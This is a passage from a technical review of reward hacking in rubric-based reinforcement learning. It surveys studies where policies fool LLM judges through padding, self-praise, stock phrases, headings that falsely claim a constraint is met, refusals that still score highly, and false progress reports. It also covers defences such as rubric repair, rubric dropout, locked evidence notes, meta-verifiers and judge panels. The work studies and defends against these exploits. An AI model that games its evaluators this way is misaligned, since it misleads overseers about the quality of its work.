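where Σ₊ runs over the criteria with positive weights, Σ₋ over those with negative weights, and the last sum over all of them. An answer thus earns credit for each merit it has and each fault it avoids.

Suppose somebody who takes a blood thinner asks whether ibuprofen is a good idea for a sprained ankle. The rubric has three criteria:

- The answer warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding (weight 5).
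- It suggests rest and ice (weight 3).
- It recommends a scan without giving a reason (weight −2).

An answer that gives only the warning earns (5 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. An answer that suggests rest and ice but leaves out the warning earns (0 + 3 + 2) / 10 = 0.5, even though the warning is the only item whose omission could hurt the user.

This reward can go wrong in two ways. If the second answer adds "be careful with painkillers" and a lenient judge counts that as the warning, the reward wrongly rises to 1.0. A stronger judge can fix this problem. But if an answer meets all three criteria and also claims that ice heals torn ligaments overnight, it earns 1.0 even from a perfect judge, because no criterion covers false claims.

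### What weak and strong judges let through

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured the two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using automatically generated rubrics. In each field, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The strong judge costs much more to run, which is partly why weak ones remain common.

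A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but its grades were never used as rewards. The three models come from different companies but may still share some errors. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both fields.

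Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues listed the criteria that the training judge now accepted but had not accepted at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject. If the judge newly accepts ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. The measure is conservative because a criterion doesn't count as exploited if even one panel member accepts it.

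With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points in medicine with the weak judge.

Part of the rise may be a side effect of the measure. When a policy stops improving, it gains few genuine new credits, so the judge's random errors make up a larger share of the new credits. But results on an outside test, HealthBench, also suggest a real loss. On this set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to that score.

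Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted all 53,447 false credits by the kind of mistake:

- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge gave full credit for some of them.
- In 34.6%, the judge credited something that the answer left unstated, such as the reason for a recommendation.
- In 29.4%, the judge accepted a related idea, or the right general topic, in place of the specific claim.

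The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the different types occurred in nearly the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign of a basic limitation in checking rubrics, rather than a problem with one model. Clearer instructions may not fix it, since the grading prompt already told the judge to reject a criterion if any part of it was unmet. However, the sorting of mistakes into types relied on language models and covered only two judges.

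Running three leading models at every check is expensive, so the team devised a warning signal that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap. They show the policy the rubric and have it write ten answers to each question. They then compute how likely the same policy would be to write those answers without the rubric. For an answer a, the gap is

log π(a | question) − log π(a | question and rubric),

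divided by the answer's length in tokens and averaged over all the answers. It is normally negative. A value near zero means that the policy already writes much as it would with the rubric in front of it.

Within each run, the gap tracked the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak judge, the gap and the panel's score both peaked midway through training, while the judge's own reward kept rising until the end. A developer could therefore use the gap to decide when to stop training. The benefit was small in the runs where the team measured it. Stopping at the gap's peak gave a panel score at most 0.13% below the best, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below for stopping at the peak of the judge's reward. The gap also uses the rubric as its standard, so it can't reveal a fault that the rubric leaves out.

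### Faults that the rubric leaves out

Such faults were common even with the strong judge. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with that judge against the untrained model on 500 questions. With the rubric, the three panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the questions. When they judged without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained policy did worse.

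| Quality | Untrained | Trained with the strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in the balance of the rubrics. In a sample of almost 13,000 criteria, 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and only 8.6% rewarded correctness or the absence of a fault. This is hard to avoid because a rubric's author can list the facts an answer should contain but can't list every way of being misleading or long-winded. During training, the policy met more of the criteria for presence (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of those for absence. Its answers almost tripled in length and contained more false claims.

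The judges without a rubric still had instructions to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, which favours the untrained model's shorter answers. The scale for factual correctness also depends on the number of errors, so a longer answer can lose points without being less reliable per claim. Meeting more of the rubric had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were false. The study shows that the rubric and another reasonable standard give sharply different ratings, and readers who value thoroughness may find the trained policy less bad than its overall score suggests.

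The strong judge also helped by this standard. In medicine, overall quality fell by 0.95 points under the strong judge, compared with 2.26 under the weak one. In science, it fell by 0.31 points, compared with 1.65. Each of these settings had only one training run.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem instead to adding up the criteria. In a weighted sum, an answer can make up for missing the most important criterion by meeting several easy ones. The team trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on physicians' criteria that were not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained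 model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

Before any training, the team edited the model's answers and recorded how the reward changed. Naming one more relevant item, without discussing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points. A policy could therefore raise its reward by dropping the key advice and naming another relevant item.

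The team next kept the wording of the criteria but changed how the verdicts were combined. Appropriateness reached 34.9 when a group of criteria earned credit only if all of them held, and 36.7 when the whole list received a single score. The team's full method, ProRubric, rewrites each group as one description and adds a clause that cancels the group's credit for a failure such as delaying urgent care. This method reached 36.8. Making the answers 42% shorter gave only 27.1, so length was not the main cause.

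Grouping has drawbacks. If all three criteria in the ankle example formed one group, an answer that gave the warning but left out rest and ice would score zero, just like the answer without the warning. With a single group per rubric, all the answers in about two thirds of the GRPO groups received the same reward, so these groups provided no training signal. Grouping also creates more criteria with several parts, the kind judges most often credit too easily.

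Even the best of these variants stayed more than 17 points below the untrained model on appropriateness. Training the model to imitate example answers from the same dataset, with no judge or reinforcement learning, gave a score of 66.3, but at the larger scale it lowered the model's score on a science test by 12 points. Regrouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss, so missing criteria could still explain much of the rest. Ordinary rubric training lowered appropriateness in medicine, science and dialogue but raised it by 16 points in writing.

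### Which biases a policy finds first

A real judge has many biases, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting or when the exploitation began. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHERRL, a testbed that adds one known bias to the reward. One language model scores the answer against the rubric. Another checks the answer for a chosen feature, and the reward increases by a bonus, normally 0.5, if the feature is present. The policy receives only the total, but the researchers can track the rubric score and the bonus separately.

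They trained Qwen3-4B with four biases in turn, on instruction-following tasks and on HealthBench. The biases favoured certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular format. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs, but when it began varied widely.

| Task | Bias | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
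| Instruction following | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

The odds ratio comes from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. It is the odds that a successful answer contains the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does, so a value above 1 means the feature is more common in successful answers. Within each task, hacking began earlier in runs with a higher ratio. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a feature along with the successful answers it appears in, and that the policy takes longer to discover that a feature raises the reward if it appears mostly in unsuccessful ones. Six runs are too few to establish this firmly, and the order doesn't hold perfectly when the two tasks are combined.

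Once discovered, an exploit seemed to spread faster the more easily the policy could produce it. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the words, blessings and self-praise at least 95% of the time but the format only 66%. The format exploit was also the only one that spread slowly. Its share of high-scoring answers took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30%, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0.

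On HealthBench, training without an added bias raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1. Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for the start of hacking in the training logs, without seeing the separate scores. Its estimates were off by a total of 120 steps across the six runs, while simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation missed the hacking in three of them.

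For anyone choosing a judge, the most worrying result is how late the problems appeared. Self-praise took more than 450 steps to appear here, and the refusals in Liu and colleagues' experiment took 700 to 1,000, so a trial of a few hundred steps would have missed both problems. But CHERRL's bonus is a simple, fixed reward for one feature, and a real judge's biases may be weaker or less consistent, so the step counts themselves won't carry over.

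### Repairing the rubric

Defenders of rubrics accept that a fixed list has gaps and propose ways to fill them. The most direct way is to add negative criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues describe earlier work on instruction following in which policies wrote long evaluations of themselves to fool the judge. The developers responded by adding criteria against such tricks. Negative criteria take effort to write and cover only faults that somebody has already noticed or imagined.

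*RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to find and fix gaps in a rubric before training starts. The model writes a bad answer that earns full marks under the current rubric. If a separate check confirms a serious defect, the model revises the rubric so that the answer no longer passes, and the cycle repeats up to seven times. In one example, the rubric checked only whether the answer named Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that placed Paris in Asia received full marks. The revised rubric also checked the location.

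Across nine test sets, accuracy at identifying the better of two answers was 70.1% with rubrics written in one pass and 77.1% with rubrics that had been attacked and repaired. Policies trained with the repaired rubrics also performed best in 13 of 15 comparisons. But the same model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, wrote, attacked and repaired the rubrics, so a defect it can't recognise may survive every round.

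Other methods revise the rubric during training, when they can learn from the policy's actual exploits. Some draw new criteria from comparisons between pairs of answers. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the policy's errors to revise the criteria and set new weights, while keeping the original rubric's requirements. This can catch exploits that nobody predicted, but only after they have appeared and been recognised as errors. If the model that revises the rubric is as easy to fool as the judge, an invented usage policy could get past both.

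*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the criteria unchanged but ignores a random 30% to 50% of them at each step. It ignores the same criteria for every answer in a GRPO group so that the scores remain comparable. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion earns nothing on the steps that ignore that criterion.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and periodically checked it with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per token. Without dropout, which ignores half of the criteria, the stronger judge's score on a medical test peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. Dropout raised the stronger judge's average score late in training by 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. It slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and the science score fell 16.4 points from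 its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers had the opposite effect and left the medical score below that of ordinary training.

The evidence supports using stronger judges to reduce false credit. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, a stronger judge made far fewer errors and roughly halved the loss of overall quality in medicine. It is still unclear how to check the strongest judge. Researchers measured most of these fixes with a more capable language model, and Liu and colleagues' policy got high scores from two such models by refusing to do the task.

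## Requiring evidence and reasons before a verdict

Liu and colleagues' gold judge gave a 9 to an answer that refused the task. If the judge had been required to quote a passage from the answer for each of the user's requirements before scoring, it would have found none.

A structured rationale requires the judge to give its reasons in a prescribed form before it scores. A judge that must cite passages for each criterion has less room to form an impression first and then look for reasons to support it. Others can also check its reasons, since looking up a quoted passage takes much less work than grading the answer again. A program can at least confirm that the passage exists.

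Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, built a judge called RULERS. A language model first turns a human scoring guide into a checklist, which stays the same for every text. The judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and cites evidence from the text, and a program checks that the citation follows the rules for that kind of item. A statistical model fitted to 200 human-graded examples then converts the marks into a grade. On student essays, GPT-4o's agreement with human graders was 0.44 when it gave a grade directly and 0.71 with RULERS, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the small model Llama-3.1-8B, agreement rose from 0.20 to 0.68.

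The rival methods in that comparison had no human-graded examples to fit to, which explains part of the gain, though not all of it according to Hong and colleagues. On summaries, both Llama judges did better with another method. No policy was optimized against the judge, so the results concern accuracy on ordinary texts.

There is also evidence against asking for reasons at all. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, the verifier that best resisted exploitation, xVerify, gave no reasons. They argue that a misleading answer can steer whatever the judge writes before its verdict.

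Part of the disagreement comes from failing to distinguish the judge's reasons for its score, the policy's reasons for its answer, and checks on those reasons. Checks may be needed because either set of reasons can be false or irrelevant. A careful format for the judge's reasons does not stop a policy from padding its own.

### Labels that should make no difference

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether structure stops a judge from rationalising. For each document in their main tests, a language model wrote two summaries with the same meaning. A judge then chose the better one or declared a tie. The researchers varied the labels on the summaries, which gave their supposed origin as either a language model ("LLM") or older software that copies out key sentences ("TradML"). There were five conditions:

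- **Blind:** the summaries have no labels.
- **Truth:** each summary has the label assigned to it as correct. (In these pairs one model wrote both summaries, so even this label carries no information about quality.)
- **Flip:** the two labels are swapped.
- **Placebo:** the summaries carry badges that sound credible but mean nothing.
- **Reveal-After:** the judge decides with swapped labels, then sees the correct ones and may change its verdict.

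Since the texts stay the same, a good judge should give the same verdicts in every condition. Outcome anchoring is a shift in verdicts, compared with the blind condition, towards the summary that the label favours. In rationale anchoring, the judge keeps the same verdict but changes its explanation to suit the label, for instance by calling the same summary "mechanical" once it is labelled as the work of older software.

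Tapwal and colleagues compared three ways of judging. In the first, the judge gives a verdict and a brief explanation. In the second, it reasons through accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The third is their own method, Proof-Before-Preference.

Suppose the document is a ferry company's annual report. Both summaries state that passenger numbers fell by 4%, that one route closed in October and that a new ship will arrive in 2027. Summary 1 is labelled "LLM" and summary 2 "TradML". A judge reasoning through the four criteria might write that both are accurate and concise, that summary 1 gives a fuller picture, and that summary 2 reads like a string of extracts, and then pick summary 1. The remarks about the fuller picture and the string of extracts only repeat what one would expect from the labels, although they look like applications of the criteria.

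Proof-Before-Preference divides the work into steps:

1. **Collect.** For each summary and each criterion, the judge writes a short note and quotes the words that support it. Under completeness, it quotes the fall in passengers, the closure and the new ship from both summaries.
2. **Lock.** The judge can no longer change the notes.
3. **Score.** The judge gives each summary 0 to 5 points per criterion, using only the notes. The notes on completeness list the same three facts, so both summaries get a 5.
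4. **Rank.** The judge adds up the points. If both summaries have 18 out of 20, the verdict is a tie.

The table shows the verdicts of one judge, Gemma-2-9B, on 1,000 pairs. Each cell gives the number of ties, choices for summary 1 and choices for summary 2, in that order.

| Method | Blind | Truth | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 0 / 540 / 460 | 0 / 1000 / 0 | 0 / 960 / 40 |
| Four criteria | 840 / 97 / 63 | 215 / 680 / 105 | 240 / 540 / 220 |
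| Proof-Before-Preference | 937 / 34 / 29 | 925 / 39 / 36 | 928 / 39 / 33 |

The other four judges, also small open models, behaved similarly when they saw the "correct" labels. With the four criteria, they declared a tie on most pairs until the labels appeared, and then mostly chose summary 1. In the Reveal-After condition, judges changed their verdict in 76% to 85% of cases with direct judging and 76% to 82% with the four criteria, but only 5% to 22% with Proof-Before-Preference.

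The results for swapped labels are harder to interpret. The counts barely differ from those with the original labels, and Tapwal and colleagues say in one place that direct judging resists the false labels and in another that it follows them. Adding labels clearly changes the verdicts, but it is unclear whether the judges act on what the labels mean.

The judges' explanations changed even when their verdicts did not. The study compared the explanations' embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers, and reported a drift of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, where two embeddings at right angles would score 0.5. A score above 0.5 is odd for two comments on the same pair of texts, so the size of this effect is doubtful. By a separate measure, the explanations for about 43% of Mistral-7B's unchanged verdicts contained wording that matched the label, but the figure was 10% or less for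 three of the five judges.

### Why criteria alone can make matters worse

Tapwal and colleagues also changed the style of one summary, either by padding it with redundant text or by making its tone more confident. The share of verdicts for the altered summary rose by 4 to 11 percentage points with direct judging, by 8 to 14 points with the four criteria, and by at most 2 points with Proof-Before-Preference. Judges that used the four criteria were therefore easier to sway than judges with no structure.

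A list of criteria gives a judge's existing preference more ways to affect the scores. The judge can count padding as completeness and a confident tone as accuracy or fluency, so it can find a plausible reason to favour its preferred summary under nearly every criterion. Nothing forces it to apply the same standard to the other summary. Locking helps because the judge must write down the evidence for both summaries before scoring either, so a label can affect the scores only by influencing those notes. This can still happen because the labels remain visible while the judge chooses its quotations.

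The test of criteria may have been weak. Tapwal and colleagues describe the method as reasoning before the verdict, but the prompt they print only names the four criteria and then asks for the verdict before the explanation. If the judge follows that order, its written reasons can't affect its verdict.

The pairs also favoured Proof-Before-Preference. Two people who compared 100 of them called 94 and 92 of them ties, so a judge that answered "tie" every time would have done very well. When the judges compared a language model's summaries with those of the older software, they chose the model's at least 97% of the time, but the paper doesn't break the results down by judging method. Tapwal and colleagues didn't test whether Proof-Before-Preference still finds the better summary when there is one, and they didn't train a policy against any of these judges. A policy would learn little from a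 judge that mostly declares ties, and it might learn to write sentences that look good when quoted.

### Checking that the stated flaws exist

A judge can follow the required format and still give false reasons. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, noticed that ordinary training allows this when they were training a verifier for mathematical proofs. The verifier lists the flaws it finds, then scores the proof 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors and 0 if it has a fatal one. If mathematicians scored the proof s and the verifier scores it s′, the verifier earns a reward of 1 − |s′ − s|, provided that it keeps to the format. It can therefore earn the full reward for a correct score even if the flaws it lists don't exist.

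Suppose a proof deserves 0 because step 3 divides by a quantity that could be zero. A verifier that misses this error but flags step 7, which is sound, still receives the full reward for scoring the proof 0. Anyone who used its critique to revise the proof would rewrite the wrong step.

Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second verifier, the meta-verifier, to check whether the flaws described in the first verifier's analysis exist and justify its score. They trained it on analyses that mathematicians had graded for quality. They then multiplied the first verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so inventing a flaw could reduce the reward to zero. On held-out proofs, the average grade of the first verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before.

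The meta-verifier gave those grades, which had also been the training reward. Some of the rise could therefore come from analyses that score well with the meta-verifier without being sounder. But its task is comparatively easy, because confirming a flaw at a named step takes less skill than searching a whole proof for flaws. The meta-verifier can't reveal flaws that the first verifier missed, so Shao and colleagues run the first verifier many times on the same proof and have the meta-verifier check each objection. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human grading of new proofs, and they report that its grades agreed well with experts' in spot checks.

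They used the same check on the policy's own reasons. The policy writes a proof and then a review of it, and its reward is

0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score × quality of its review).

A worthless proof receives a reward of 0 if the policy's own review rates it perfect, and 0.24 if the review correctly identifies and explains the failure. A perfect proof with a sound review receives 1. This rewards the policy for finding its own errors, and most of all for fixing them before it answers. Every term still depends on the verifier, so a wrong proof that the verifier mistakenly accepts as perfect can also receive 1.

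Mathematicians graded the finished system's best proofs and found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. That is good evidence that the policy had learned to prove theorems and not merely to score well with its verifier. Shao and colleagues don't separate the meta-verifier's contribution from the rest of the method.

### Rewarding judges for sound reasons

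Outside mathematics, judges can also reach the right verdict for poor reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the same answer as the human experts. o3 compared the advertisements with the limit, whereas o3-mini accepted the answer's own claim to meet it, praising the answer for having "Under 100 Characters" in its heading.

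A policy can exploit such a judge by adding the heading and ignoring the limit. The weakness may never show on ordinary answers, because careful answers often have helpful headings too, but training can produce answers that have the heading without the care.

Wang and colleagues found that ordinary training, which rewards judges only for correct verdicts, encourages poor reasons. They trained judges based on Qwen3 models this way, using GRPO, and compared their reasons with those of human experts. The share of the experts' reasons that the judges also gave fell from 25% to 21%. The share of the judges' reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. The training gave no extra reward for checking evidence, so it favoured habits that took less effort.

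They then multiplied the reward for the verdict by a score for how well the judge's reasons matched the experts'. The judge now gave 37% of the experts' reasons, and one-sided praise almost disappeared. During training, its verdicts were about as accurate as those of the judge rewarded only for verdicts, so accuracy would not have revealed the difference. When they rewarded only the reasons, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

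In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) show that a judge that often reaches correct verdicts for unsound reasons can harm the policy it trains. They compared two judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, that were almost equally accurate on three benchmarks. On one of these, HelpSteer3, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts and Qwen3-14B for 40%. Each judge then supplied the reward for training a Qwen3-8B policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed on outside tests, while the other kept improving.

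The two judges differ in size and training as well as in their reasons, so this comparison alone doesn't identify the cause. Lai and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by starting every judge from the same model, Qwen3-14B. They trained one on verdicts alone and rewarded another only when its verdict was right and its reasons agreed with a reference explanation. Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the reference explanations.

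| Judge | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts with unsound reasons | Average score of its policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no further training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| Trained on verdicts | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

The first two columns come from HelpSteer3, and the last is an average over eight tests, on which the policy scored 53.9 before training. All of the improvement over that score came from three tests of general conversation. One was Arena-Hard-V2, where Liu and colleagues' policy had scored well on creative writing by refusing tasks. But the policy in the last row also did better than the verdict-only judge's policy on mathematics and science questions with fixed answers, where a good score is much harder to fake. Wang and colleagues also trained a better policy with their improved judge, but they tested it only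 on Arena-Hard-V2.

Both methods depend on reference explanations, which are expensive if people write them and may carry a model's biases if a model does. A judge could also have good reasons that the reference lacks. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents DeCert, a method that needs no references. It scores a judge's explanation separately for soundness (whether its claims are supported), coverage (whether it deals with the important differences) and decision support (whether the claims are enough to justify the verdict).

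To assess decision support, DeCert assumes that the rejected answer is better on every criterion the explanation leaves open. For programming questions, correctness has a weight of 0.40, following instructions 0.25, completeness 0.20 and clarity 0.15. If the judge has established only that answer A is more correct, B might be better on the other three criteria, and A's margin could be as low as 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20. The verdict for A may be right, but the stated reasons don't establish it. If the judge has also shown that A is clearer, A's margin is at least 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10, so A wins even if B is better on the remaining two criteria.

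Sun and colleagues used these scores to prefer well-argued judgments over poorly argued ones with the same correct verdict. They then edited answers to change an important point and checked whether the judge's explanation changed too. After training, a judge based on Llama-3.1-8B updated its assessment in 89% of cases, up from 65%. In 11% of cases, down from 34%, it repeated a claim that was no longer true. This is a better test than asking whether an explanation sounds reasonable, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove that the stated reasons produced the verdict, and they didn't use the judge to train a policy.

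### When the policy supplies the reasons

When the reward depends on the policy's own reasons, the policy can learn to write whatever reasons score best. Researchers can rarely measure how good those reasons really are. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can compute their quality exactly. Rules allow or block an AI agent's request based on ten features, such as the user's role and the destination of the data. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so the program can try them all and find every minimal set of features that settles a decision. The policy reads the rules, the request and the decision, and explains the decision in a few sentences.

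Suppose a request is blocked because of three features: an intern sent it, it contains passwords, and it goes to a public website. No smaller set settles the decision, and the other seven features are irrelevant. Precision is the share of cited features that are relevant, and recall is the share of the three that the explanation cites. The exact reward combines them as

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

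with deductions for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision. A simpler reward, common in research on explanations, asks only how far the cited features suffice to settle the decision.

| Features cited | Sufficiency reward | Precision | Recall | Exact reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three relevant ones | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two of the three | Below 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| The three and five irrelevant ones | 1 | 0.375 | 1 | 0.55 |

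The last row matches the scores of a real explanation from late in training. A sufficient set stays sufficient when irrelevant features are added, so padding doesn't lower the sufficiency reward, and it reduces the risk that the policy leaves out a feature that matters.

Arunkumar and colleagues trained a small policy, Qwen3-4B, for 150 steps with each of several rewards, while the program recorded the exact reward, which began at 0.731 on held-out tasks. When the policy was trained on the sufficiency reward, that reward ended at 0.940, but the exact reward fell to 0.667. Training on the exact reward raised it to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another, an average of 0.871.

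To predict such failures before training, they measure each reward's selection error, the probability that the reward scores the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counting as half. In the table above, the sufficiency reward correctly ranks the first explanation above the second, ties the first with the third, and wrongly ranks the third above the second. Its selection error on these three pairs is (0 + 0.5 + 1) / 3, or 0.5. The figures below come from a larger set of prepared explanations for the training tasks.

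| Reward used in training | Selection error | Features cited, start to end | Exact reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 5.3 to 3.9; 4.0 to 3.8 | 0.838; 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | 6.0 to 7.5; 5.1 to 8.6 | 0.667; 0.639 |
| Recall without precision | 0.193 | 6.1 to 7.4 | 0.692 |
| Correct decision only | 0.453 | 6.2 to 4.6 | 0.714 |
| Language model lists the cited features | 0.090 | 5.3 to 4.2 | 0.865 |

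(Cells with two values show two runs.) Padding appeared under both rewards that ignored precision. The explanations became slightly shorter as the number of citations grew, so a monitor that tracked only length would have missed it.

Selection error alone doesn't predict the damage. The reward for a correct decision had the highest error but did less harm than the sufficiency reward. Almost every explanation stated the decision correctly, so on 137 of the 150 steps all the answers in a group got the same score and the policy learned nothing. Arunkumar and colleagues found that the damage grew roughly in proportion to selection error multiplied by the share of steps on which the policy learned something, and grew faster for rewards that overrate explanations than for those that underrate them.

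In ten further comparisons with different software, models and settings, the sufficiency reward always did worse than the exact one, but only by 0.02 to 0.10, compared with an average of 0.22 in the original runs. None of the explanations tested accounts for the smaller gap.

The language-model judge did no measurable harm, ending at 0.865 against an average of 0.871 for the exact reward. Claude Haiku only identified which features an explanation cited, while the program still determined whether they were relevant and penalised the padding. This result, from a single run, supports using a language model to read the reasons and a program to score them, but not leaving the whole judgment to the model.

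Even the exact formula can reward padding in some settings. When the team tested the trained models on five real access policies, the padding model cited nearly every feature and got the highest combined score, 0.779, even though its precision was close to the lowest.

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) shows that an agent's own account of its progress can also mislead a judge. Unlike padding, which consists of true statements about the request, this account may be false, so its claims need checking against records of what happened.

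### Working parts and format

The most useful part of a structured rationale is a check on the reasons, with a result that can change the reward. This part also has the best evidence, because Lai and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both trained better policies with judges that had been penalised in training for giving unsound reasons. The check must penalise irrelevant reasons as well as false ones, because otherwise a policy can earn credit by citing everything. A program that only confirms that each quotation exists would not prevent this.

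The verdict also has to depend on the reasons. Locked notes and DeCert's worst-case calculation are two ways to do this. A related idea is commit-first judging, in which the judge writes its own answer before it may use the policy's. The evidence for locking is weaker because it comes from small judges and from pairs of summaries that were mostly ties.

Headings, named criteria and long explanations are only formatting unless something enforces them. A judge can fill them in after it has reached a verdict, and in Tapwal and colleagues' style tests the named criteria made judges easier to sway. This also explains how xVerify could do well without writing any reasons, since nobody would have checked them.

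## Panels of different models as independent reviewers

A judge that must cite evidence still can't quote a fault that it doesn't recognise, whatever the format. A panel has several models, usually from different companies, judge the same answer and combines their verdicts. Its advocates expect models with different makers and training data to make different mistakes.

The argument for panels goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who studied juries in 1785. If equally reliable voters are each right more often than wrong, and they err independently, the majority is right more often than any one of them. Adding voters brings the majority's chance of being right closer to 100%.

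Suppose that three independent judges each accept 20% of wrong answers. All three accept a given wrong answer with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, or 0.8%. At least two accept it with probability

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104,

or 10.4%. A majority vote roughly halves the false-positive rate, and a unanimous rule divides it by 25. The unanimous rule also rejects more correct answers. If each judge accepts 90% of those, a majority accepts 97.2% of them, but all three accept only 72.9%. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026), a study of unanimous committees that judge database queries, recommends the rule for deployments that put safety first.

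Under the unanimous rule, an exploit has to fool every judge. A verifier that accepts "Thought process:" as a complete answer does no harm if another judge rejects it. Independent judges would therefore make exploits much harder to find, but not impossible. Once a single answer fools all three judges, training makes that kind of answer more common, so the policy doesn't produce wrong answers at random.

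### Early results

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) reported an influential early success with a panel of three small models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. The main baseline was a single GPT-4 judge, which cost seven to eight times as much to run. The table shows agreement with human graders (Cohen's kappa) on three sets of factual questions with reference answers.

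| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best single member of the panel | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel clearly beat GPT-4, but GPT-4 was a weak baseline on this task. Verga and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 brought in its own knowledge when it only had to compare an answer with the reference. Telling it not to overthink raised its agreement on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725. The panel scored slightly higher than its best member on two datasets and slightly lower on the third. It did better at ranking chatbots, where its ranking correlated with the public's at 0.917, compared with 0.883 for its best members.

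Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) had already tried a similar idea with learned reward models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. They combined the five scores by taking the average, taking the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. Taking the lowest score is the numerical counterpart of the unanimous rule.

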